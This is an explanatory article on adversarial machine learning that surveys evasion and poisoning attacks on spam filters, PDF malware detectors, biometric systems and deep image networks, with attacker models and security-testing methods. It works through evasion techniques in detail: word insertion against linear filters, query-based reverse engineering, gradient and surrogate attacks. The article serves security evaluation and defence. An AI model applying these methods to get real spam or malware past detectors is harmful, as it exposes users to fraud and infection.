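# Attacks on supervised classifiers and the security evaluation of machine learning

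## Classifiers, attackers and the terms used to describe them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, and of ways to make those programs withstand attack. Most of the early work dealt with supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign inputs to classes such as spam and legitimate mail. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained classifier misjudges it. For example, a spammer might misspell a telltale word. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting classifier makes errors.

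Since 2004, researchers have developed attacks of both kinds and a method for testing a classifier's security. The tester states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, computes the best attack under those limits, and measures the damage. Researchers later extended the attacks and the method to programs that learn without labels, which required changing some of the definitions.

### A spam filter and its parts

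Spam filtering was the running example of the early papers, and a simple spam filter shows how a supervised classifier works. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes a type of filter used in several real products, including SpamAssassin and SpamBayes. The designer first fixes a list of *n* words. The filter then represents each message as *n* numbers, called features, one for each word. A feature is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if not. The features don't record word order or repetition, so two messages built from the same words have identical features. Biggio and colleagues tried lists of 1,000 to 20,000 words.

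Training needs labels as well as features. Biggio and colleagues took 20,000 messages from a public collection of spam and legitimate mail, trained on the first 10,000 in order of date and kept the next 10,000 for testing. From the training messages a learning algorithm computes a weight *w*ᵢ for each word and a constant *w*₀. The score of a message with features *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ is

*g*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *w*₀

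and the filter labels the message legitimate if the score is below zero, and spam otherwise. A classifier of this form, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, is a linear classifier. Suppose that "pills" has a weight of 2, "meeting" and "agenda" have weights of −1 each, and the constant is −0.5. A message that contains only "pills" from the list scores 1.5 and goes to the spam folder. Add "meeting" and "agenda" and the score falls to −0.5, so the same sales pitch reaches the inbox.

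The algorithm picks the weights by making the errors on the training messages small. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the general form that much of statistical machine learning shares. Among all classifiers *f* of the permitted kind, the algorithm looks for the one with the smallest value of

Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*)

The sum runs over the training examples, *y* is the true label of the example *x*, and ℓ is a loss that measures how bad a wrong prediction is. The term ρ measures how complicated the classifier is, and λ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. Without that penalty, an algorithm that is flexible enough can fit the quirks of its training set and do badly on new examples.

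Once deployed, the filter applies its weights to unlabelled mail. It can let spam through (a false negative) or block a legitimate message (a false positive), and for most users the false positive is much worse. Many filters also retrain periodically on recent mail.

### The stationarity assumption

Weights computed from last month's mail help classify next month's only if the two are similar. Many learning methods therefore assume stationarity, which means that the data a classifier meets in operation follow the same probability distribution as its training data. Barreno and colleagues explain that, under this assumption, low error on the training set can serve as a proxy for low error on future data. The usual ways of estimating accuracy also depend on this assumption. In cross-validation, a designer repeatedly splits one collection of data into a part for training and a part for testing.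 Both parts come from the same source, so a good result provides little evidence about how the classifier will perform once somebody begins to manipulate its inputs. Biggio and colleagues conclude that evaluating security requires a different kind of test.

Distributions also change when nobody is attacking. People write about new subjects, and legitimate mail in June differs from that in January. Researchers call this concept drift and have built learners that adapt to it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, argued that such learners do not solve the spammer problem, because they allow for data that changes with time but not for data that changes as "a function of the classifier itself".

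Barreno and colleagues later wrote this dependence down as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*, and the attacker chooses a procedure *A*. Training data *X* arrive from some distribution, and the algorithm produces the classifier *f* = *H*(*X*). The attacker's procedure then produces the distribution of the data that the classifier will face in operation:

*P*ᴱ = *A*(*X*, *f*)

Under ordinary drift, *P*ᴱ changes over time, but under attack it also depends on the classifier *f*. Data collected before a filter is deployed contain no trace of the coming change, because spammers cannot yet react to the filter. Spammers look for the words on which the filter relies, whereas new subjects in legitimate mail may or may not involve those words. Retraining does not solve the problem, because *P*ᴱ changes again in response to the new *f*.

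Dalvi and colleagues report that simple statistical spam filters worked well until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Filter makers adapted. In 2005, according to Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017), spammers started putting their text inside images, where a word-based filter could not read it. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images. Spammers then defeated the extraction by adding random noise, much like the distorted lettering that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

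Frequent retraining is the natural remedy for drift because it lets a learner follow slow changes in its data. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues pointed out that an adversary can then try to steer those changes, and that a gradual attempt may be hard to notice. Evasion and poisoning both break stationarity, evasion by changing the operational data and poisoning by changing the training data.

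Biggio and colleagues keep the assumption only for samples that the attacker leaves untouched. They treat each class as a mixture of these samples, which still follow the original distribution, and attack samples, which follow a distribution that the attacker controls.

### Origins, and a dispute about the starting date

The first systematic papers came from spam filtering. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues modelled the classifier and the spammer as two players who each know the other's costs and pay-offs. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied one who learns about it by sending test messages. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, recall a talk at the 2004 MIT Spam Conference in which a practitioner, John Graham-Cumming, showed how to use a second spam filter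 to find words that get mail past the first. Barreno and colleagues (2006) posed the general question in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* Using a network intrusion detector as their example, they asked whether an adversary could get one particular intrusion past a learning system, or degrade the system so far that its administrators would switch it off.

In 2013 the problem surfaced again among researchers who were not working on security. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied what deep neural networks, the many-layered models used in modern image recognition, had learned. They found that a change too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, and they named such altered inputs "adversarial examples". Many of these images also fooled networks trained on different data. In the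 same year Battista Biggio and colleagues at the University of Cagliari published a closely related method, developed to test malware and spam detectors. Both groups treated the search for a damaging input as an optimisation problem.

The result on deep networks drew far more attention, and many later papers date the whole field from 2014, when it appeared at a conference. Biggio and Roli call this the primary misconception about the subject. They cite the spam papers of 2004 and 2005, the 2006 classification of attacks, a 2007 workshop at a major machine-learning conference, and a specialised annual workshop that had reached its tenth edition by 2017. Even before the spam papers, Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint readers with fakes made of plastic-like material. Biggio and Roli also object that researchers who started from 2014 rediscovered known techniques, such as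 crafting an attack on a substitute model and then using it against the real one.

Biggio has a stake in the question as a co-author of the 2013 security paper, but other evidence supports the objection. The taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also dates the evasion of spam filters to 2004 and treats the two discoveries of 2013 as independent. It lists theoretical work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988 as an even earlier case of evasion, but that date is doubtful. Kearns and Li studied an adversary who corrupts a share of the examples from which a program learns, so Barreno and colleagues classify their work under attacks on training data. 1988 is therefore a reasonable date for the theory of poisoning, and 2004 for the evasion of learned classifiers. The study of the same weakness in deep networks began in 2013 and 2014.

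### Three axes for sorting attacks

Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006 to sort attacks along three axes, and in 2010 they worked the scheme out with examples from spam.

The influence axis concerns the attacker's access to training. A causative attack alters the training data. An exploratory attack exploits the classifier after it has been trained, sometimes by first probing it with test inputs. Later authors mostly call causative attacks "poisoning" and exploratory attacks "evasion", though "evasion" is slightly too narrow because an exploratory attacker may only be gathering information.

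The security violation axis classifies attacks by the harm they cause. An integrity violation gets malicious items past a system that otherwise works normally. An availability violation degrades the output so widely that the system becomes useless. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues tied availability mainly to false positives, meaning blocked legitimate traffic. Their 2006 paper and the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues include both false positives and false negatives, as long as there are enough of them. Huang and colleagues also added a third violation, privacy, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner.

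The last axis, specificity, ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. A targeted attack aims at one or a few samples, such as a particular message, while an indiscriminate attack succeeds with any sample of a broad class.

The axes are independent, so influence, the two original violations and specificity combine into eight classes of attack. In one of the 2010 examples, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer mails the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" to people whose filters retrain on incoming mail. Both messages use the same words, so a filter that records only which words occur treats them as identical. If the filter learns that the harmless version is legitimate, it will pass the pitch. This is a causative integrity attack. It is targeted if the spammer has only this pitch to send, and indiscriminate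 if any of many variants would do.

Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on the learning component of a system. They suspected that anyone who wants to cause an outage without touching the training data has easier ways to do it. They did imagine one such attack, in which someone floods a filter with emails containing images that take a lot of computation to analyse. NIST's current taxonomy calls attacks of this sort energy-latency attacks and reports them against neural networks for both images and text.

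"Targeted" has two meanings in the literature. In much work on deep networks, a targeted attack makes the model output a particular wrong class, for instance by making it label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Biggio and Roli call this error specificity and distinguish it from the choice of which samples to attack, which is the older meaning of "targeted". An attack meant to get one particular image misclassified, whatever the wrong label, is targeted only in the older sense.

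### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

The three axes sort attacks into kinds but do not measure their strength. To test a classifier, a designer also needs to know how much the attacker can change and how much the attacker knows. Huang and colleagues, and later Biggio and colleagues, therefore moved towards a fuller attack model. Biggio and Roli's version has four parts.

The attacker's goal combines the security violation with the attack's specificity, and the tester expresses it as a quantity that the attacker tries to maximize. For an indiscriminate integrity violation, this quantity could be the fraction of spam that the filter accepts.

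An attacker's knowledge of the target covers four components: the training data *D*, the feature set *𝒳*, the learning algorithm *f* and the quantity it minimises, and the trained parameters *w*, such as the word weights of the spam filter. Biggio and Roli write these as θ = (*D*, *𝒳*, *f*, *w*).

Capability covers the attacker's influence on training or operational data and the limits on each change. Many of these limits come from the application. For example, a spammer controls the text of a message but not its route or arrival time, and a malware author has to keep the program working. Huang and colleagues distinguish two common models. In an insertion model, the attacker can add a limited number of samples and write them freely, as a spammer does. In an alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the data, but only to a limited extent, which fits someone adding traffic to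 a network that others also use. Φ(*D*ᶜ) denotes all the versions of the attacker's initial samples, *D*ᶜ, that these limits permit.

The strategy follows from the other three parts. Out of all permitted versions *D*′ the attacker picks the one that best serves the goal:

*D*\* ∈ arg max 𝒜(*D*′, θ), with *D*′ in Φ(*D*ᶜ)

where 𝒜 measures how effective the attack is, given what the attacker knows. For the spam filter described above, Biggio and colleagues let Φ contain every message that differs from the original in at most a set number of words, and the best attack is the message in Φ with the lowest score *g*. By raising the permitted number of words step by step, a tester can see how quickly the filter gives way.

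### How much the attacker knows

Under perfect knowledge, which many authors call the white-box setting, the attacker knows all four components of θ, though few real attackers do. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a study of one widely used type of classifier, acknowledges that it is generally unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the training data, but makes that assumption to analyze the worst case. An attacker who knows less should do no better, so the damage under perfect knowledge gives an upper bound. Biggio and Roli call such bounds empirical. They hold only if the tester has found an attack close to the best one.

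Huang and colleagues justify generous assumptions about what an attacker knows by appealing to Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They recommend treating the learning algorithm as public, as cryptographers do with the cipher. They consider secrecy about the training data more defensible, since organisations often protect user data anyway. They also warn against assuming that the attacker knows everything, because testing against such an attacker can make a usable system look hopeless.

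In the limited-knowledge, or gray-box, setting, the attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but has neither the training data nor the trained parameters. The attacker then collects similar data, perhaps labels it by querying the target classifier, and trains a surrogate model to stand in for the target. An attack that works on the surrogate often works on the target too. An attacker who does not know the kind of algorithm can guess one and do the same.

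The black-box setting is at the far end, and sources disagree about how little the attacker knows. NIST defines it as an attack with minimal knowledge of the system, and sometimes "no knowledge at all", apart from the ability to submit queries and read the answers. Biggio and Roli doubt that an attacker can know nothing else. Anyone who attacks a classifier knows what it is for, and so knows roughly what data it was trained on. For example, a model that tells animals apart was trained on pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes will affect the features. If a malware detector monitors what programs do when they run, adding code that never executes will change nothing it measures, however many queries the attacker sends. Attackers of image classifiers already have this knowledge, because everyone knows that the inputs are pixels. Biggio and Roli therefore describe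 the "zero-knowledge" attacker as one who can estimate every component in θ but knows none exactly.

The disagreement is partly about words. NIST's definition concerns what the attacker knows about how the model was built, whereas Biggio and Roli consider what anyone must know for a manipulation to have any effect. Biggio and Roli's substantive point is sound, and it is useful because a tester who writes "no knowledge" leaves out the attacker's guesses about the data and features, which can determine whether the attack works.

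### Three attacks described with the model

The table applies the model to three attacks, the last of which comes in two versions.

| Attack | Influence | Violation | Specificity | Attacker's knowledge | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertion in spam | Exploratory (evasion) | Integrity | Indiscriminate | Features, type of classifier, weights | A limited number of words in each spam message |
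| Fake fingerprint | Exploratory (evasion) | Integrity | Targeted | Identity of the victim, traits that the system checks | The fingerprint presented to the sensor |
| Tainted training mail, dictionary version | Causative (poisoning) | Availability | Indiscriminate | As little as the victim's language | New messages in the training mail |
| Tainted training mail, focused version | Causative (poisoning) | Availability | Targeted | Some words of the message to block | New messages in the training mail |

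Word insertion is the attack from the earlier example, in which adding "meeting" and "agenda" got a sales pitch into the inbox. Biggio and colleagues assume that the spammer knows every weight and can also disguise words that count against the message. The attack is indiscriminate because the spammer wants as much spam as possible to get through and does not care which messages do. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) covers recent experiments in which inserted words, synonyms and spam words broken up by spaces still got spam past learned filters.

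Biggio and colleagues consider a fake fingerprint attack on a system that compares a person's face and fingerprint with stored templates and combines the two similarity scores. An impostor claims to be a registered user and presents a replica of that user's finger. The impostor doesn't know how the system combines the scores and gets no feedback from it. Biggio and colleagues are much more generous about the impostor's capability. They assume the replica scores exactly as well as the real finger would, which they admit may be too pessimistic. An attacker can thus be assumed to have little knowledge but high capability, which is a good reason to state the two separately.

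The spam filter SpamBayes scores every word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate messages, then combines the scores of the words in a new message to label it spam, legitimate or unsure. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who taints the filter's training mail by sending messages full of ordinary words, in the simplest case a whole dictionary. The recipient marks these messages as spam, the filter retrains, and the scores of those words go up. Legitimate mail then starts going to the spam folder. A user who loses enough of it may turn the filter off, which lets the attacker's advertisements through. In the focused version of the attack, the messages include only words likely to occur in one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

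Huang and colleagues chose which violation to study here based on the attacker's capability. An integrity attack, which would poison the filter so that it lets spam through, was unrealistic because users would have to mark spam-like training messages as legitimate, and they are hard to fool in that direction. An availability attack was easy because users readily mark a strange message full of random words as spam.

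### Learning without labels

All of these attacks involve a classifier with known classes and labelled examples. In unsupervised learning, as Barreno and colleagues defined it in 2006, the training data have no labels. An anomaly detector builds a model of normal data and flags anything too far from it. Clustering groups unlabelled data points by similarity. Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled data with a task made from the data itself, such as predicting the next word of a text or matching two views of the same image.

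## Evasion: changing an input so that a trained classifier errs

The easiest target for evasion is a linear filter whose weights the attacker knows. Suppose a spam filter gives "free" a weight of +2.0, "winner" +1.5 and "meeting" −1.8, has a constant of −1.0, and labels a message spam if the score is above 0. A spam message containing "free" and "winner" scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.5. Removing "free" lowers the score to 0.5, so the filter still catches the message. Adding "meeting" as well lowers it to −1.3, and the message gets through. A single change would not be enough, because the score has to fall by 2.5 and the largest single drop is 2.0.

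The same procedure works for any number of words. A spammer lowers the score by deleting a word with a positive weight or adding one with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by the size of the word's weight, regardless of the other changes. So the spammer ranks the changes from largest to smallest reduction and works down the list until the score is below the threshold. No other set of *k* changes lowers the score by more than the top *k*, so this greedy procedure needs the fewest changes.

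The rule can fail when some changes cost more than others. Suppose the sales pitch depends on "free", so that removing it costs 3, while removing "winner" or adding "meeting" costs 1. The greedy spammer's changes cost 4 in total. Removing "winner" and adding "meeting" costs 2 and gives a score of −0.8. Ranking changes by how much they lower the score per unit of cost finds this better answer, but it can also fail because words can only be added or removed whole.

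### A spammer with costs

Dalvi and colleagues solved this version of the problem for naive Bayes, which was the standard spam filter at the time. Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Each feature contributes log [*P*(*x*ᵢ | spam) / *P*(*x*ᵢ | legitimate)] to a sum, which the filter compares with a threshold, so naive Bayes is a linear classifier.

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues defined, the filter may pay to measure features and receives a pay-off that depends on the predicted and true classes. The spammer pays *W*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*′ᵢ) to change feature *i* from *x*ᵢ to *x*′ᵢ and earns a pay-off for each spam message that gets through. Finding an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, is generally intractable because there are too many possible strategies. Dalvi and colleagues therefore studied a sequence of moves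 in which the filter trains as if there were no spammer, the spammer finds the best response, and the filter then finds the best response to that.

For the spammer's move, let gap(*x*) be the amount by which the message's log odds exceed the threshold. Let Δ(*i*, *x*′ᵢ) be the drop in log odds from changing feature *i* to *x*′ᵢ, and let δ(*i*, *x*′ᵢ) be 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 if not. The spammer solves an integer program:

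minimise Σ *W*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*′ᵢ) δ(*i*, *x*′ᵢ)

subject to Σ Δ(*i*, *x*′ᵢ) δ(*i*, *x*′ᵢ) ≥ gap(*x*)

with at most one new value per feature. The solution is the minimum-cost camouflage of the message. The spammer sends it if it costs less than the gain from getting through, and otherwise sends the original.

The program is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time. In practice, rounding the log odds to whole units makes it manageable with dynamic programming, a technique that builds the answer from smaller versions of the same problem. Let *M*(*i*, *w*) be the lowest cost of reducing the log odds by *w* units using only the first *i* features. Then

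*M*(*i*, *w*) = min [ *M*(*i* − 1, *w* − Δ(*i*, *x*′ᵢ)) + *W*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*′ᵢ) ]

where the minimum runs over the possible values of feature *i*, including its present value at no cost. In the example above, with units of 0.1, the gap is 25 and the drops are 20, 15 and 18. Adding "meeting" costs 1 and leaves 7 units to find. Removing "winner" covers those for 1 more, so the minimum is 2. The running time grows with the gap multiplied by the total number of feature values.

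A filter can also use the spammer's strategy in reverse. If *A*(*x*) is the message that the spammer sends in place of *x*, the probability of seeing a message *x*′ among the spam becomes

*P*ᴬ(*x*′ | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam), summed over all *x* with *A*(*x*) = *x*′.

A message that scores just under the threshold thanks to a few innocent words now looks suspicious, because camouflaged spam would look the same. Summing over every possible original would take too long, but Dalvi and colleagues proved that the originals one change away from *x*′ give a lower bound on the sum, and they found that classifying with this bound worked well.

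They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. With a blocked legitimate message counted as ten times worse than a missed spam, plain naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spams. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, plain naive Bayes missed all 481. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, plain naive Bayes missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

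The aware filter faced exactly the spammer it had modelled, and each side knew the other's costs, so these figures are a best case for the defence. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest over repeated rounds, in each of which the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the filter's output and attacked that model. The contest never settled, because words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam and were dropped, then stopped being signs of spam and were added again.

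### An attacker who can only send test messages

Lowd and Meek studied a spammer who does not know the filter's weights. The attacker has one message that the filter blocks, one that it accepts, and an ideal message *x*ᵃ, the spam with the most persuasive pitch. The cost of any other message is *a*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢᵃ|, where *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. The attacker can send any message but learns only whether the filter blocks it.

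They called the task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The attacker needs only one low-cost message that the filter accepts and does not have to reconstruct the whole filter. A set of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a set of cost functions if some algorithm always finds an accepted message of the lowest possible cost. The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. If the algorithm guarantees only a message that costs at most *k* times the minimum, the set is ACRE *k*-learnable.

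For linear classifiers with continuous features, the algorithm estimates the weights by line search:

1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the accepted one. At some point the label flips, and the feature changed last must have a non-zero weight. Take the size of that weight as the unit.
2. Adjust this feature by repeated halving until the message lies almost exactly on the boundary, then move it one unit away.
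3. For every other feature, increase or decrease its value in ever larger steps until the label flips, and pin down the crossing point by halving. A feature that reaches the boundary after half a unit has a weight of 2, and one that needs four units has a weight of 0.25.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, as far as the boundary.

The attacker needs to change only one feature, because getting the same drop in score from any other feature would have a higher cost. The resulting message has a cost of at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε the attacker chooses.

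A line search doesn't work on Boolean features, such as whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether such a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete. They built a filter whose weights are a list of whole numbers and whose threshold is a target *t*, then added one feature with a tiny weight. The added feature can change the label only if some of the numbers add up to exactly *t*, and deciding whether such a subset exists is a well-known hard problem.

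If every change counts equally, a spammer can still get a message past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning the weights. The algorithm starts from the accepted message and treats it as the ideal message plus a set of changes. It undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one new change, whenever the filter would still accept the result, and it stops when neither step works. Lowd and Meek sketch the reason for the bound with a diagram of weights. If an accepted message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would be worth more than the two least useful changes in the current message together, so the algorithm could still have made a swap.

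They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both were linear classifiers, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy. The attacker could change words from one of three lists.

| Words available | Filter | Median changes | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
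| 1,000 most frequent | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most frequent | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In more than half the runs, the cost was within 17% of the minimum, and it never exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the label. Sending thousands of test messages to disguise one spam would also be hard to hide from a mail provider. But Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected that knowledge of spam would considerably reduce the number of queries.

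### Following the gradient of a nonlinear classifier

A linear classifier uses the same weights for every input, so the attacker can rank the changes once. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input. The attacker can instead use the gradient ∇*g*(*x*), which lists how fast the score *g* rises with each feature at *x*. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights.

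*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) formulates the attack as minimising *g*(*x*) while keeping *x* within a distance *d*ₘₐₓ of the original sample *x*⁰. The attack repeatedly computes the gradient at the current point and takes a small step against it. If a step leaves the permitted region, the attack moves the point back to the region's edge. It continues after the label flips, because a defender could catch a sample just past the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly.

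One of their targets was the support vector machine (SVM), which scores an input by its similarity to selected training examples:

*g*(*x*) = Σ αᵢ*y*ᵢ*k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *y*ᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is a learned weight, and *k* measures similarity. A common choice for *k* is the radial basis function (RBF), *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²). With this choice, a step against the gradient moves the sample away from nearby malicious examples and towards nearby legitimate ones.

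Descent can go wrong in regions where there was little or no training data. Nothing in training fixes the score there, so it may be flat and above zero, and the attack gets stuck. An attacker who works from an estimate of *g* also has little reason to trust that estimate far from any data. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate samples, and minimised

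*F*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) − (λ/*n*) Σ *k*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*)

where the sum runs over *n* legitimate samples, *h* sets how far the influence of each one reaches, and λ sets the weight of the term. The sum estimates how densely legitimate samples lie around *x*. When they used the attack to turn a handwritten 3 into a 7 in the eyes of a linear SVM, the version without the density term produced an image that barely looked like a 7, though the classifier accepted it. With the term, the image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The price is a less direct path, which usually takes more changes.

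The main experiment by Biggio and colleagues concerned malware in PDF files. The features counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. Removing an embedded object may corrupt a PDF, but adding objects is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files. Adding five to ten keywords got nearly every malicious file past a linear SVM. The attack on the SVM again used the greedy rule, repeatedly raising the count of the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually "/Linearized".

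SVMs with RBF similarity were harder to evade. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but only because plain descent often stopped after a few steps where their scores were almost flat, far from the boundary. Evasion became far more successful once Biggio and colleagues added the density term, so testing with only the plain attack would have overstated the networks' security. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments with first showing that attackers can evade nonlinear malware detectors, contrary to an earlier report.

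### Adversarial examples in deep networks

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change *r* that makes a network give an image *x* a chosen label *l*:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with all pixels of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1.

Since an exact solution is hard to compute, they minimised *c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*) with a standard numerical method and searched for a suitable constant *c*. They found a successful change for every image they tried on every network. Random noise did much less harm. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% right after they added noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

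Szegedy and colleagues looked for the misclassified point nearest the original input, whereas Biggio and colleagues looked for the most confidently misclassified point within a fixed distance of it. The second aim suits an attacker better if the target may differ from the model used to compute the attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behavior can explain adversarial examples, which many researchers had at first attributed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If a linear model has weights *w* and an attacker adds η to the input, the score changes by *w*·η. If the attacker can change each of *n* pixels by at most ε, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average magnitude of a weight. With 784 pixels, an *m* of 0.1 and an ε of 0.05,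 the score moves by 3.9, although no pixel changes by more than a twentieth of its range. With more pixels, a smaller change to each has the same effect on the score. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, partly because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train.

This suggested an attack that needs only one gradient, the fast gradient sign method:

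*x*′ = *x* + ε sign(∇ₓ*J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *J* is the training loss, θ the network's parameters and *y* the correct label. With ε = 0.25, one type of deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of them.

One step is a crude approximation when the loss surface curves. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones:

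*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + α sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ᵗ, *y*)))

where α is the step size, *L* the loss, and Π moves the point back into the permitted region around the original image, as in the attack on PDF detectors. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, while admitting that isolated worse points might exist. Much of the later work on training networks to resist attack, which a later section covers, relies on this conjecture.

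The greedy word attack and the gradient sign step solve the same problem under different limits. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) approximate the loss as linear and find the change of limited size that raises it most. If the limit applies to the total size of the changes, as with a budget of words, the best change alters only the features with the largest gradients. If it applies to each feature separately, the best change moves every feature by the full amount allowed, in the direction of its gradient's sign. If it applies to straight-line distance, the best change points along the gradient.

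The linear account explains why an attack that needs so little computation works, but some evidence contradicts it as a theory of the cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports exact measurements of where a network's output stops being linear between an image and its altered version. Moving in the adversarial direction crossed more of these breaks than moving in a random direction, although the linear hypothesis predicted none. Another explanation, which *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews alongside the linear one, is that networks rely on features that do predict the label but that small changes to the input can reverse.

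### Surrogate models and why attacks transfer

All the gradient attacks described so far require the target's parameters, so an attacker without them has to attack a surrogate model instead. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker 100 files labelled by the target detector, a fifth as many as the detector had trained on. The attack worked only slightly less often than with perfect knowledge of the detector.

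To measure transfer between networks that share no training data, Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. They altered digits so that all of them fooled the first network, but only 5.9% fooled the second. When they made the changes about half again as large, in the same direction, 43% fooled the second network, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. Altered inputs therefore often fail to transfer, but an attacker can improve the odds by making larger changes than the surrogate requires.

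Goodfellow and colleagues thought that attacks transfer because networks trained for the same task resemble the same linear classifier. They altered digits to fool a deep network, then tested a linear classifier and a much less linear model on them. When the linear classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the less linear model, the figure was 54.3%.

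Demontis and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. Let ∇ℓ̂ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss and ∇ℓ that of the target's. The attacker moves the input a distance ε along ∇ℓ̂, and under the straight-line approximation the target's loss rises by

Δℓ ≈ ε ‖∇ℓ‖ *R*, where *R* = (∇ℓ̂·∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖).

*R* is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when the surrogate's gradient points the same way as the target's, and the attack then does as much damage as one computed on the target itself. When *R* is 0, the attack has no effect. The size of the target's gradient, ‖∇ℓ‖, also affects the damage, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues add the surrogate's instability as another factor. If the surrogate's loss changes a lot when the attacker trains it on a different sample of data, an attack computed on it may exploit a quirk that the target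 doesn't share.

They tested this on handwritten digits and Android malware, with an attacker who knew the features but could not query the target. Attacks built on simple surrogates, which were trained with a heavy penalty on complexity, usually transferred better than attacks built on complex ones, because the simple surrogates' gradients were more stable and closer in direction to the target's. Cutting the attacker's data to a fifth made little difference on the digits. Simpler targets also had smaller gradients and were harder to evade than more complex targets of the same classifier type.

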